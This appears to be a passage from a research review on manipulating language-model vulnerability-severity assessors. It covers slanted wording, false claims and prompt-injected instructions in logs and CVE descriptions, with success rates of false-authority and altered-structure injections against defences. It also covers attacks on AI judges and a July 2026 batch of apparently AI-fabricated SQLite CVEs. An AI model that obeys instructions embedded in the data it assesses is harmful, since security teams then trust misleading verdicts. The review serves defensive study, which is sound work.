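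Feng and colleagues treat this as a violation of the standard, which is a bit too strict, because human analysts do something similar. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that its analysts choose worst-case values when details are missing. For libraries, the CVSS 3.1 guide tells analysts to assume the worst reasonable use and to state that assumption where they can, according to *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a summary by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Whoever is right about the standard, an author can raise the score by leaving out a limiting fact if the reader, whether a person or a model, assumes the worst.

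A single wrong metric can be enough to change the severity level. The table applies each error to an invented flaw.

| Error | Correct vector | Wrong value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible impact read as demonstrated | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N | C:H | 7.5 (High) to 9.1 (Critical) |
| Large impact read as a change of Scope | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | S:C | 8.8 (High) to 9.9 (Critical) |
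| Missing information read as the worst case | AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H | AV:N | 8.4 (High) to 9.8 (Critical) |

Some misreadings change the score but not the severity rating. If a flaw gives an attacker full control once a victim opens a malicious document, a wrong Scope value raises its score from 7.8 to 8.6, but the rating stays High.

But the errors add up. In the photo gallery example, slanted wording about code execution raised the score from 2.7 to 7.2. Adding a change of Scope raises it to 9.1. If the reporter also leaves out the administrator account and the assessor assumes that an attacker needs no account, the score is 10.0, even though every sentence in the report could be true. Leaving out the administrator account alone would raise the score from 2.7 to 5.3, the same score that the false claim produced in that example.

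Feng and colleagues derived these explanations from only four reports, and nobody has counted how many of the errors on the other 236 have the same causes. The explanations get some indirect support from the fact that the models did worst on types of flaw whose severity depends on context that reporters tend to omit. Median accuracy across all prompted and fine-tuned models was 28.6% for unrestricted file uploads, compared with 62.5% for access-control flaws. However, most of these types have fewer than 20 reports, so their exact ranking is unreliable.

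### From a bias to an attack

The benchmark estimates how far the models' scores were from the agreed ones on average. In the notation of the first section, with scores as outputs, that is the average of f(x) − y. An attacker cares about f(x′) − f(x), the change that the slanted wording causes, so these results don't give an attack success rate. To measure that change, a tester would have to alter the text, keep the flaw the same and see how far the score moves.

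An assessor's average bias can differ completely from its sensitivity to wording. One that added two points to every score would be badly biased, but rewording a report would not raise its score any further. Another might be right on average and still shift a score by three points whenever a reporter wrote "could lead to".

The reporters in the benchmark wrote for human triagers and did not know that a language model would read their reports. They also had the usual incentive to exaggerate, so the reports presumably already contain plenty of slanted wording. Without neutral versions of the reports, nobody can tell how much of the overestimate comes from that wording.

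Some of the bias probably has nothing to do with persuasion. Dixit and colleagues scored flaws from short CVE descriptions, using a fine-tuned language model and a word-weighting method that calculated the score from its predicted vector. Both gave scores that were 0.33 points too high on average. The language model recognised 11.4% of the Low flaws and the word-weighting method 6.2%. Word weighting can't process an argument, so a persuasive impact section can't explain its errors.

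A more likely cause is that Low flaws made up less than 2% of the training data. When the researchers gave rare levels more weight in training, the word-weighting method recognised 19.2% of Low flaws. An assessor may therefore overrate a minor flaw because its training data contained so few.

A predictable bias is useful to someone who wants a higher score. A bounty hunter who knows that models tend to treat speculation about impact as fact doesn't need to search for a strange phrase that confuses one particular model, because ordinary bounty-report prose may be enough to raise the score. Platforms would also find this hard to punish, since words like "could" are normal in vulnerability reports.

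One comparison in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. It uses the earlier report about a missing password check when a user changes an account's e-mail address. Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that the new address would allow a password reset and then an account takeover. After another model instance rewrote the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the score fell to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, led to a score of 2.4.

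The scores for the same flaw spanned 3.7 points, from Medium to Low. This is only one report, and the rewriting also removed some material, so we can't use it to estimate an average shift. But it shows that a strong model's score can depend heavily on how someone presents a flaw.

### Why inflation looks easier than deflation

Feng and colleagues attribute the upward errors to the difference in what high and low scores require. One plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires ruling out all such routes. Reporters rarely supply the evidence needed to rule them out, and bounty hunters have no incentive to supply it.

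Leaving out the conditions of an attack is therefore a risky way for a vendor to seek a lower score, because the assessor may assume the worst and raise the severity. The vendor would have to include reassuring details instead, such as that the attacker needs an administrator account. The lower score is then correct unless those details are false, in which case the vendor is lying rather than slanting the description.

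The argument is weaker for the most serious flaws. With an annotated example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B rated only two reports Critical, so at least 41 of the 43 Critical reports received a lower level or no valid score, even though nobody had tried to deflate them. Under the same conditions, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 46 reports Critical. A vendor who wanted a Critical flaw to pass as High might have to slant the wording quite a lot with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but might not need to slant it with Qwen2.5 7B.

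Assuming the worst about missing details may fail for official descriptions too. Suppose a flaw crashes a server and also lets an attacker run code on it. A vendor can truthfully write that the flaw causes a crash and leave out the rest. The result looks like a complete description of a less serious flaw, so an assessor has no obvious gap to fill.

*Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that results from one kind of text carry over poorly to another. It tested a small language model, trained on NVD descriptions, on the raw public reports that appear before a flaw has a CVE record. The model's average error rose 47%, from 0.89 points on NVD descriptions to 1.31 on the raw reports. These figures don't show whether the raw reports push scores up or down. They are still a good reason not to assume that the upward bias on Huntr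 reports would be equally strong, or even in the same direction, on vendor advisories.

Ma and colleagues reduced the error on raw reports to 0.72 with a system that first discards irrelevant sentences. It then uses a large language model for the four metrics about how an attack works, and a small trained classifier for Scope and the three kinds of damage. This division is relevant because reporters have the most room to exaggerate when they describe damage. A classifier trained on early reports might be less affected by exaggerated claims than a large model that infers a wider scenario from them, or it might simply react to the alarming words.

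### Do newer models still overrate severity?

All eight models in the benchmark are old by late-2026 standards. Feng and colleagues doubt that newer ones would remove the problem, because accuracy did not rise with capability in their test. DeepSeek-R1, the one model built for step-by-step reasoning, did worse than GPT-4o. These results are weak evidence about models several generations newer. The researchers plan to test frontier models systematically once they have the funding.

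The tests so far cover two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, on four reports. Opus had a copy of the CVSS specification and a tool for running code, and it calculated every score correctly from the vector it had chosen. When the prompt allowed it, both models marked Attack Vector and Privileges Required as undetermined on all three library reports instead of silently choosing a value.

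In the e-mail case, Opus inferred a takeover, which suggests that current models can still mistake possible damage for demonstrated damage. Its score of 6.1 is higher than the NVD's but lower than Huntr's, so the size and direction of the error depend on which of those two scores is correct.

Larger samples exist for Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic uses the model to find flaws in open-source software and rate their severity. The model works from source code rather than a stranger's report, so no outside author is trying to persuade it, and any overestimate comes from its own judgement.

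Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated High or Critical and that people, mostly at independent security firms, then checked. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as High or Critical, so they rated about 31% of the real flaws below High. The sample has no findings that the model rated Medium or Low, so it could reveal overestimates but not underestimates.

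The gap looks wider when maintainers do the rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings High or Critical, while the maintainers of the affected software rated 51.3% of them that high. The selection problem applies here too, because Anthropic (2026) prioritizes Critical and High findings when it reports flaws. Maintainers may also prefer a lower rating for their own software, as the SQLite dispute suggests.

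WaveSpeedAI, citing a write-up by Anthropic's red team, reports that expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and chose the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and a severity within one level in 98%. These much more favourable results are hard to reconcile with the maintainers' ratings. The 198 reports may have been unusually clear-cut, or the contractors may have applied a standard closer to the model's.

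The ledger can't settle the matter because it lists severity levels but no CVSS vectors, as Garrity complained in an earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity only as the assessor's rating of impact, so Claude and the maintainers may not even have used the same scale. If Anthropic published the vectors, outsiders could check which metrics Claude overrates and whether it makes the same mistakes Feng and colleagues found in bounty reports.

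## Can false claims or embedded instructions change the verdict?

Besides slanting the wording, an author can put false facts into a description (false context) or add text telling the model to do something else (an embedded instruction). Researchers have changed AI models' verdicts with both, but mostly in tests on source code and security logs. No large published study seems to have tested either on CVSS scoring.

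### Corrupted evidence and corrupted tasks

The file-sharing server from the first section has a flaw that scores 9.8. Suppose the vendor falsely writes that an attacker must already be working on the machine with administrator rights. Even a model that reads this claim correctly and follows the CVSS standard will return 6.7, which is 3.1 points too low because the claim is false.

Now suppose the vendor describes the flaw accurately but adds an instruction to rate it Low. The evidence still supports a score of 9.8. If the assessor returns 3.9, it has followed the vendor's instruction instead of assessing the flaw.

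The notation from the first section makes the difference exact. Let s(x′) be the score that a perfect reader would derive from a manipulated description x′ and nothing else. The assessor's error then has two parts:

f(x′) − y = [f(x′) − s(x′)] + [s(x′) − y]

The left bracket is the reading error, and the right bracket is the gap between the text and the facts. The false claim about administrator rights produces a gap of −3.1 and no reading error, while the embedded instruction produces a reading error of −5.9 and no gap. Slanted wording also causes a reading error, because the text still supports the right score.

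Developers often warn the model in its prompt that the description is untrusted data and that it must ignore any instructions there. This can make the model less likely to follow embedded instructions. It doesn't protect against false claims, because a statement like "the attacker needs an administrator account" isn't an instruction. Honest advisories contain the same kind of statement, and the assessor needs it to choose a value for Privileges Required.

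A broader warning to distrust whatever the author claims creates a different problem. Most CVE descriptions are a couple of sentences of unsupported claims, so an assessor that ignored all such claims would have almost nothing to score. If it ignored only the reassuring ones, it would overrate the risk in honest reports, which is already a common error.

The two kinds of manipulation also require different checks to detect. If an assessor follows an embedded instruction to lower the score, its CVSS vector will probably contradict the description, for example by listing high privileges as required when the author wrote that no account is needed. A reader can catch this by comparing the two. If the assessor accepts a false claim, the vector will match the description, so the reader has to check an outside source to find the error.

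Whether embedded instructions work also depends on the assessor's design. A trained classifier has no written instructions to override, so it processes an order in the description as ordinary text. But its verdict still depends on how the description is written. *VLAI* (2025), which presents a severity classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, warns that vendors could lower the predicted severity by leaving out key technical terms or describing the impact vaguely.

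### Telling a model that code is safe

The best controlled evidence on false context comes from code review. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models source files from open-source projects and asked whether each file contained a vulnerability. They started with 250 pairs of files, each with one version from before a real flaw was fixed and one from after. Three of the vulnerable files were empty, which left 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones.

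Each model judged every file under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. The neutral prompt made no claim about security. Two others suggested that the file was vulnerable, one weakly and one by asserting that it contained a specific type of flaw. The last two suggested that the file was secure, again one weakly and one strongly. The task and the code were the same under all five framings, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the claim.

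The table shows the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable under the neutral prompt and under the strong claim that the code was safe.

| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral (%) | Vulnerable files, "safe" (%) | Patched files, neutral (%) | Patched files, "safe" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 3.6 | 96.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 79.4 | 92.8 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 53.8 | 95.2 | 49.2 |
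| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 8.5 | 68.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 | 75.5 | 95.7 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 71.2 |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 240 of the 247 vulnerable files to only nine. DeepSeek V3 found the missing input check behind CVE-2012-0976, an old website flaw, under the neutral prompt, but it missed the flaw when the prompt described the file as secure.

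Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 6.9 points, the one drop of the six that was not statistically significant. But the test treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different files, so it may have missed a small real effect.

A weak suggestion of safety had much less influence on most models. It cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate to 74.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's to 14.6%, but the other four lost less than two percentage points each. Those four changed many answers only when the denial was firm and specific. This offers little protection, because someone writing a dishonest description can make a firm denial as easily as a vague one.

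### When a model flags almost everything

Detection rates above 95% are less impressive given how often the models also flagged patched files. Under the neutral prompt, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of patched files, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of both vulnerable and patched files. A "vulnerable" verdict from most of these models was therefore very weak evidence that a file still had the flaw in question.

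Some of the flags on patched files were correct, because the files contained other flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 of these flags by hand and found that 181 were false alarms. For Claude Opus 4.5, 57.5% of the sampled flags pointed to real defects, so the 88.0% in the table greatly overstates its false alarm rate. When models raised a false alarm, they had most often overlooked a protection in the code or misstated what the code does.

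When the prompt described the code as safe, the models flagged fewer vulnerable files and also raised fewer false alarms on patched ones. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing, and it could barely tell vulnerable files from patched ones in either case. The gap between the flag rates for vulnerable and patched files widened from 1.7 points to 20.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 7.7 to 17.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. The false claim seems to have made these models less likely to flag files, but no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

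The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, Opus identified the actual flaw in 54.0% of its correct detections and Sonnet in 42.4%. With the false claim of safety, these shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying by the detection rates shows that Opus found the actual flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 55% under the false claim, while Sonnet found it in about 41% and 44%. So most of the detections that Sonnet lost under the false claim were probably lucky guesses.

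GPT-4o-mini correctly identified only eight of the 247 flaws when the prompt contained a claim that they did not exist. A lucky guess has some value if it leads an engineer to open the right file, but nobody can open every file when a model flags nearly all of them.

The experiment shows little about whether false claims can inflate the verdict, because a model that already flags 97% of files as vulnerable can't flag many more. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate had the most room to rise, and it flagged 82.0% of the patched files when the prompt asserted a specific flaw. But the weaker suggestion that a flaw might exist lowered its rate to 43.2%, and nobody has explained why.

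### False claims about a CVE

Two smaller studies used real CVE records. *LLM-Assisted Proactive Threat Intelligence for Automated Reasoning* (Paul, Alemi and Macwan, 2025) combined GPT-4o with a searchable database of CVE records, EPSS scores and flaws known to be under attack. The system retrieves entries related to a user's question and passes them to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation.

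To test the system, researchers told it that CVE-2024-3273, a flaw in some D-Link storage devices, was of low severity, though its CVSS score is 9.8. The search failed to find the relevant record, and the model replied that it could not confirm the claim. When the researchers looked up the CVE by its identifier and supplied the correct record along with the same claim, the model rejected the claim and gave the score as 9.8.

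This was a single example, and an easy one once the model had the record, because the record contained the score. The model did not accept the false claim in either attempt. The prompt told it to admit when it didn't know something, which probably helped. In the second attempt, it could also check the claim against the record. The weak component was the search, which Paul and colleagues also blamed.

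In that test, the user's claim was false and the database was correct. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, studied what happens when the retrieved record is wrong. They asked three open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, about 500 severe CVEs from 2016 to 2025. The question gave only the CVE's identifier, and in one version the researchers supplied a different CVE's description as the retrieved text.

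For example, CVE-2024-5756 is a flaw in a WordPress email plugin that lets an attacker without an account extract data from the site's database. When Gemma 3 received a record about another plugin, it described that plugin's flaw as CVE-2024-5756 and said the attack worked only if an administrator clicked a malicious link. An assessor that made this mistake would set User Interaction to Required instead of None, the correct value, and the score would be too low.

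To see whether this was typical, Fayyazi and colleagues estimated how much of each answer came from the retrieved text, the question and the model's own knowledge. They compared the numerical representations of the words in each. Across the 500 CVEs, the models relied on a wrong record about as much as on a correct one. For the two larger models, the measure was over 95% accurate at distinguishing answers based on the correct record from answers given with general information or none. But it can't identify false records, because the models use them in the same way as correct ones.

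These results show how much the models relied on the text they received, but not how many answers were wrong or how far a severity score would move. The wrong records were also genuine descriptions of other flaws, not lies written to be convincing.

What the models had learned in training offered little protection. When given no record, Gemma 3 answered the question about the e-mail plugin by inventing a flaw in a VMware server product. A model trained on data about a well-known flaw might detect that a description doesn't fit it, but its training data won't cover a flaw published this morning.

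### Embedded instructions in security logs

The most detailed results on embedded instructions come from Pandey and Bhujang, whose threat model appeared in the second section. They generated artificial log entries of common attacks and added manipulative text to a field an intruder would control. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

The study compared four kinds of manipulation: direct commands to the model to disregard its earlier instructions; orders falsely attributed to a security administrator; text that imitated trusted parts of the input, such as an analyst's final verdict; and commands disguised as encoded data.

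Each kind was tested against four levels of defence. The baseline had none. The next put labels around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. The last two kept the labels and warning. One also blanked out suspicious phrases, and the other also restricted the output to a few fixed answers.

Four manipulations, three tasks and four defences make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious log entries and 80 harmless ones. In the labelling task, a manipulation succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. In the recommendation task, it succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. In the summary task, it succeeded if the summary followed the injected instruction, left out the attack or concluded, against the evidence in the log, that the activity was harmless.

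| Task | Manipulation | No defence (%) | Labels and warning (%) | With filter (%) | With fixed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label | Altered structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary | Direct command | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary | Altered structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
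| Recommendation | Direct command | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommendation | Altered structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

The table omits disguised commands because they never worked. They still serve as a rough control, because they show that the model recognised the attacks when the extra text had no effect.

Direct commands were almost as weak. They never changed a label, probably because they are the best-known kind of injection and developers train models to resist them. With no defence in place, false authority changed about 82 of the 120 labels (68%).

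Summaries were the easiest task to manipulate. Without a defence, altered structure succeeded in 96% of them, but none of these summaries was explicitly labelled "benign". The model instead omitted the attack, played it down or wrote that no action was needed. Software that checked the summaries only for that label would have missed nearly all of the successful manipulations.

The labels and warning are close to the defence that developers often give an assessor, and they worked unevenly. They cut the success rate of false authority from 68% to 15% when the model chose a label, but only from 49% to 44% when it wrote a summary. The second drop is within the margin of error of about seven to nine points either way. The warning had no effect on altered structure in the labelling task. Because false authority combines a false claim with an order, the test can't show which of the two the warning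 weakened.

Adding another defence sometimes made attacks more effective. With fixed answers, false claims of authority changed 33% of verdicts, compared with 15% for the labels and warning alone. That difference is too large to dismiss as noise. Pandey and Bhujang suspect that the restricted choice pushed more doubtful cases towards benign, but they didn't test that explanation.

Averaged over all the manipulations and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. This average makes the defences look stronger than they are, because it includes two manipulations a competent attacker would not use: disguised commands, which never worked, and direct commands, which rarely did. For false authority and altered structure alone, the average fell from 50.5% to 33.2% with labels and a warning, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with fixed answers.

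The success rates also cover only the malicious entries, so they don't show how many harmless entries each defence caused the model to flag. This matters because a model can resist deflation by flagging everything, as GPT-4o-mini nearly did with source code under the neutral prompt.

### Why older attacks are a poor guide

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicts a language model's responses without calling one, and calibrated it to published research on embedded instructions. It predicted that, without a defence, direct commands would change 92% of labels, but the real figure was 0%.

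The simulation predicted that altered structure would succeed in 95% of undefended summaries, close to the real figure of 96%. But across the 48 conditions, its predictions missed by an average of 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was only 0.22 for labels and below 0.5 for the other tasks. A developer who relied on the simulation would have spent effort on direct commands and underestimated how well altered structure works against the defences.

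The same caution applies to the log study. It tested one small, older model on artificial logs. Newer models may resist false authority as easily as GPT-4o-mini resisted direct commands, but they may also have weaknesses that nobody has tested yet.

AI judges are models that grade other texts. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found that adding a phrase of only a few words to a text could make several of these models give it the top score, whatever its quality. The phrase also worked on models they had not designed it for, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

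Judges that graded each text separately were much easier to fool than judges that compared two texts. An assessor that assigns CVSS scores also grades each description separately, so it shares the design that was easier to fool. But the study used models several generations behind today's, and its texts were summaries and chatbot replies, not vulnerability reports.

A later study, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), tested ten AI judges with 15 kinds of attack and eight defences, and found no family of models that was robust throughout. A result for one model may not hold for a related one, which is a good reason to test the particular model and prompt that an assessor uses.

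### From code and logs to vulnerability descriptions

The code experiment's results are probably too optimistic for vulnerability scoring. The models could see the source code, so they could check the claim that it was safe, and Claude Opus 4.5's small drop may depend on that ability. An assessor that receives only a description has no code to inspect, and a newer model can't make up for the missing evidence by reading more carefully. If the description is false but plausible, better reading will produce the wrong score more reliably.

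The results may also exaggerate the danger, because Alexopoulos and colleagues put the claim of safety in the prompt itself, where a model has good reason to trust it. A model might give the same claim less weight in a vulnerability description, which comes from a stranger. However, the researchers also used false claims in text that a contributor controls to get two widely used AI code reviewers to approve nearly all of the known flaws they tried to reintroduce. Removing that text restored detection in the cases where it had made the difference, but a tool that works only from a vulnerability description can't remove the description.

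The size of the effect won't carry over either. The code experiment used a yes-or-no verdict, while a CVSS score depends on eight metrics. A single false claim usually changes one or two of them, and the vendor in the file-sharing example needed two false claims to lower the score to Medium.

Choosing a severity level is similar to labelling a log entry, so given the log results, crude commands may well fail to change the level. Many assessors also write a short explanation for a human triager. That task is closer to summarizing logs, and the log summaries were easily manipulated by altered structure. An assessor could therefore return the right score with a misleading explanation, and a busy triager might act on the explanation.

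Embedding an instruction in a vulnerability description is also harder than embedding one in a log. Bug bounty reports offer the most opportunity, but bounty hunters usually want a higher severity score, and the log study measured only attempts to make an attack look harmless. Nobody seems to have measured how often an embedded instruction can inflate the score.

Direct evidence is lacking, even though researchers have tested models extensively on ordinary descriptions. Jafarikhah and colleagues tested models on more than 31,000 CVE records, whereas Paul and colleagues tested a false severity claim on only one. Feng and colleagues list manipulation as an open problem even for their own proposed report format, which separates what a reporter demonstrated from what the reporter claims. The format makes exaggeration easier to locate, but it also gives a dishonest reporter a specific field in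 which to overstate what an attacker gains. Feng and colleagues don't yet know whether software could catch the overstatement by checking that field against the evidence in the rest of the report.

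## Can a vulnerability that does not exist pass as real?

In July 2026, someone published a batch of apparently invented flaws, many of them in SQLite. Some became official CVE records and stayed in the public databases for about four days, with severity scores up to 10.0.

### From publication to withdrawal

The batch came from a new GitHub account with 55 advisories. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the affected software as SQLite, an image library and an audio library. MITRE, which is also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), issued the identifiers. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote that MITRE never contacted his team.

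The best documented record is CVE-2026-51302, because the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre logged changes to it in *CVE-2026-51302* (NCSC-NL, 2026). The record entered the log at 15:41 UTC on 27 July. Twenty minutes later, an automatic import copied the text into a ticket in Red Hat's bug tracker, *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (Red Hat, 2026). Red Hat sells a version of Linux that includes SQLite, so its customers rely on its ratings.

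A severity score followed the next afternoon. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the NVD listed the flaw as Critical, at 9.8, and that CISA agreed. The NVD also displays CISA's scores, so this may have been one judgement shown twice. Red Hat's own rating, the maximum of 10.0, reached the Dutch log just after midnight on 29 July with a list of affected Red Hat products. The rating was very unusual, since Red Hat classed only three of the 5,478 flaws it counted in 2025 as Critical.

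By then, a maintainer of Fedora, a free version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, had dismissed two other records from the same account. Nair (2026) had asked for a check in *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* on the morning of 28 July. The maintainer, Petr Khartskhaev, read the source code, failed to reproduce the flaw and closed the ticket in under five hours, calling both records "completely bogus". Red Hat's score of 10.0 for CVE-2026-51302 appeared in the Dutch log 11 hours later.

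Hipp posted a warning to SQLite's users on 29 July. About six hours later, the Dutch log gained an entry naming SQLite 3.41.0 as an affected product. On 30 July the security company JFrog published an analysis in which Berger judged 54 of the 55 advisories to be fabricated. By then Red Hat's score had dropped to 7.6. MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July. Security.NL's *'Kritiek beveiligingslek' in SQLite blijkt door AI gehallucineerd te zijn* reports that NCSC-NL also withdrew a warning, explaining that a language model had hallucinated the CVE.

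Red Hat's reduction to 7.6 would have been sensible if the flaw had only been exaggerated, but it was still wrong because the flaw did not exist. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300*, the company later did its own analysis of a related record and concluded that its products were unaffected. That page still opens with the words "A flaw was found in SQLite", and the correction comes below. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* marks another of the records as rejected but still states when someone reported the flaw and when SQLite fixed it. An assessor that retrieves only the first paragraph of such a page could treat the flaw as real.

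### How JFrog checked the claims

CVE-2026-51302 described a supposed *use-after-free*, an error in which a program frees memory and then keeps using it. This can be serious because an attacker may be able to put their own data in that memory. According to the record, a SQLite function called sqlite3ReleaseTempReg freed memory that another function, exprComputeOperands, went on using.

JFrog's researchers downloaded the source code of SQLite 3.41.0, the version named in the record, and found no function called exprComputeOperands. SQLite's developers added it to a later version in mid-2025.

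The record's description of the bug hurts its credibility more than the wrong version number, which could be an honest mistake. SQLite keeps intermediate results of a query in numbered slots called registers. When a query no longer needs a slot, sqlite3ReleaseTempReg puts its number on a list for reuse. The function doesn't free any memory, so a use-after-free can't happen in the way the record describes.

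The researchers then compiled SQLite with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory, and ran the advisory's proof of concept, a database query meant to trigger the flaw. The query ran normally. A failed proof of concept doesn't rule out a flaw, but this result is consistent with the source code.

Berger describes five more records in similar detail.

| Record | Score | Claim | What the source code shows | Proof of concept |
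|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw | The file in question did not change in 3.51.3 | Invalid query |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Error at two given lines | One line is a comment and the other reserves memory | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | Error involving jsonBlobEdit | No such function in 3.41.0 | Stopped at malformed data |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Error at lines 3555 and 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines | Stopped at malformed data |
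| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | Program reads a list after deleting it | The code clears the reference immediately | Ran normally |

JFrog sells security products and researches vulnerabilities, so a story about unreliable public records is good publicity for the company. But SQLite's code is public, so anyone can repeat JFrog's checks. Khartskhaev had already reached the same conclusion about CVE-2026-51296. He also found the code from the cited lines in newer versions of SQLite and saw no use-after-free there either, which rules out a simple version mix-up for that record.

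The total of 54 is less certain because Berger published detailed findings for only six records. MITRE's withdrawal supports the total, though MITRE may have relied partly on JFrog's work. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297* (2026) reproduces the official reason for one withdrawal, which is only that further investigation showed no security issue.

Berger also ran the advisories through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, and it flagged all of them. This is weak evidence that the advisories were fabricated. Such detectors make mistakes, and Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that the detectors assess where a text came from, not whether it is correct. For example, Berger found a real bug behind one of the 55 advisories, and GPTZero apparently flagged that one too.

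### What the description reveals

An assessor that reads only the description of CVE-2026-51302 can't make any of these checks. The description names a version, two functions, a mechanism, an attack method and three possible consequences, and at about 475 characters it is longer than most CVE descriptions. Nothing in the text shows that one function is missing from version 3.41 or that the other doesn't free memory. A model might have memorized enough of SQLite's source code to detect these errors, but it probably couldn't do this for less famous software.

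Careful reading doesn't help much either. The author wrote that an attacker could "potentially" run code, but Red Hat's first assessment dropped that qualification and set Scope to Changed. These look like two of the errors that Feng and colleagues found in language models, although a person may have made them here. An assessor who avoided both errors and counted only the crash and the leaked data would still give a Critical score of 9.1 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:H).

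If we take the correct score as 0 because the flaw does not exist, Red Hat's error is 10.0. Of that, 0.9 comes from misreading the description and 9.1 from the difference between the description and the facts. CVSS has no value that means "this flaw does not exist", so even a score of 0 would be a workaround, and an assessor that must return a vector for every description cannot reject any of them.

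Searching for more information could have misled an assessor further. By 29 July, the flaw appeared in the CVE list, the NVD and Red Hat's data. The first two carried identical text, the third paraphrased it, and all three linked to the same GitHub account. An assessor that counted them as independent confirmations would have become more confident without any new evidence.

The record also linked to SQLite's source code, but to the current version instead of 3.41. SQLite's developers added exprComputeOperands in 2025, so an assessor that followed the link would probably have found the function and taken the claim as confirmed. To discover the error, it had to check the 3.41 source, which doesn't contain the function.

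Berger lists warning signs that readers can check without reading code, such as a missing product name, no link to a fix and no mention on the developers' security page. These are useful reasons to look more closely, but genuine records often have the same gaps. A participant in Hipp's forum thread complains that MITRE routinely enters "n/a" for the affected product, and a developer's page may not yet mention a flaw that has only just become public.

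### Claude's verdict on the batch

Hipp wrote that SUSE, another Linux company, had told him it ran many of the records through Claude, which correctly identified them as fabricated.

Hipp didn't say how many records SUSE tried, which version of Claude it used, what it asked the model, or whether the model could see anything beyond the descriptions. If Claude had only the descriptions, it must have relied on its memory of SQLite or on something odd in the text. With the full advisories, it could also have examined the line numbers and queries, and with the source code of version 3.41, it could have repeated JFrog's main check. Only success with the descriptions alone would suggest that an ordinary assessor can recognise such fakes, and his account doesn't show that this happened.

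The wording of the question also matters, because Alexopoulos and colleagues showed that a suggestion in the prompt can strongly influence a model's verdict. Analysts who already suspected the records may have asked Claude whether they were fake.

Even a perfect result on this batch would be weak evidence that a tool can tell real vulnerabilities from fake ones, unless it was also tested on genuine records. If Berger's count is right, a program that called every advisory fabricated would be correct for 54 of 55, or 98%. It would be dangerous in normal use, because AI tools were also finding real bugs in SQLite. The blogger Vivian Voss writes that version 3.53.4 consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had discovered. Hipp advised users that new CVEs against SQLite are probably fake, which was reasonable that week but would be a poor permanent rule.

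### Intent and consequences

Nobody has established who wrote the advisories or why. The author may have wanted credit for finding CVEs, been testing how easily the system accepts fakes, or sincerely believed what a language model produced. Sabotage is also possible, but the batch isn't evidence of it. The invented functions and fixes look like mistakes a language model makes whether its user is careless or malicious.

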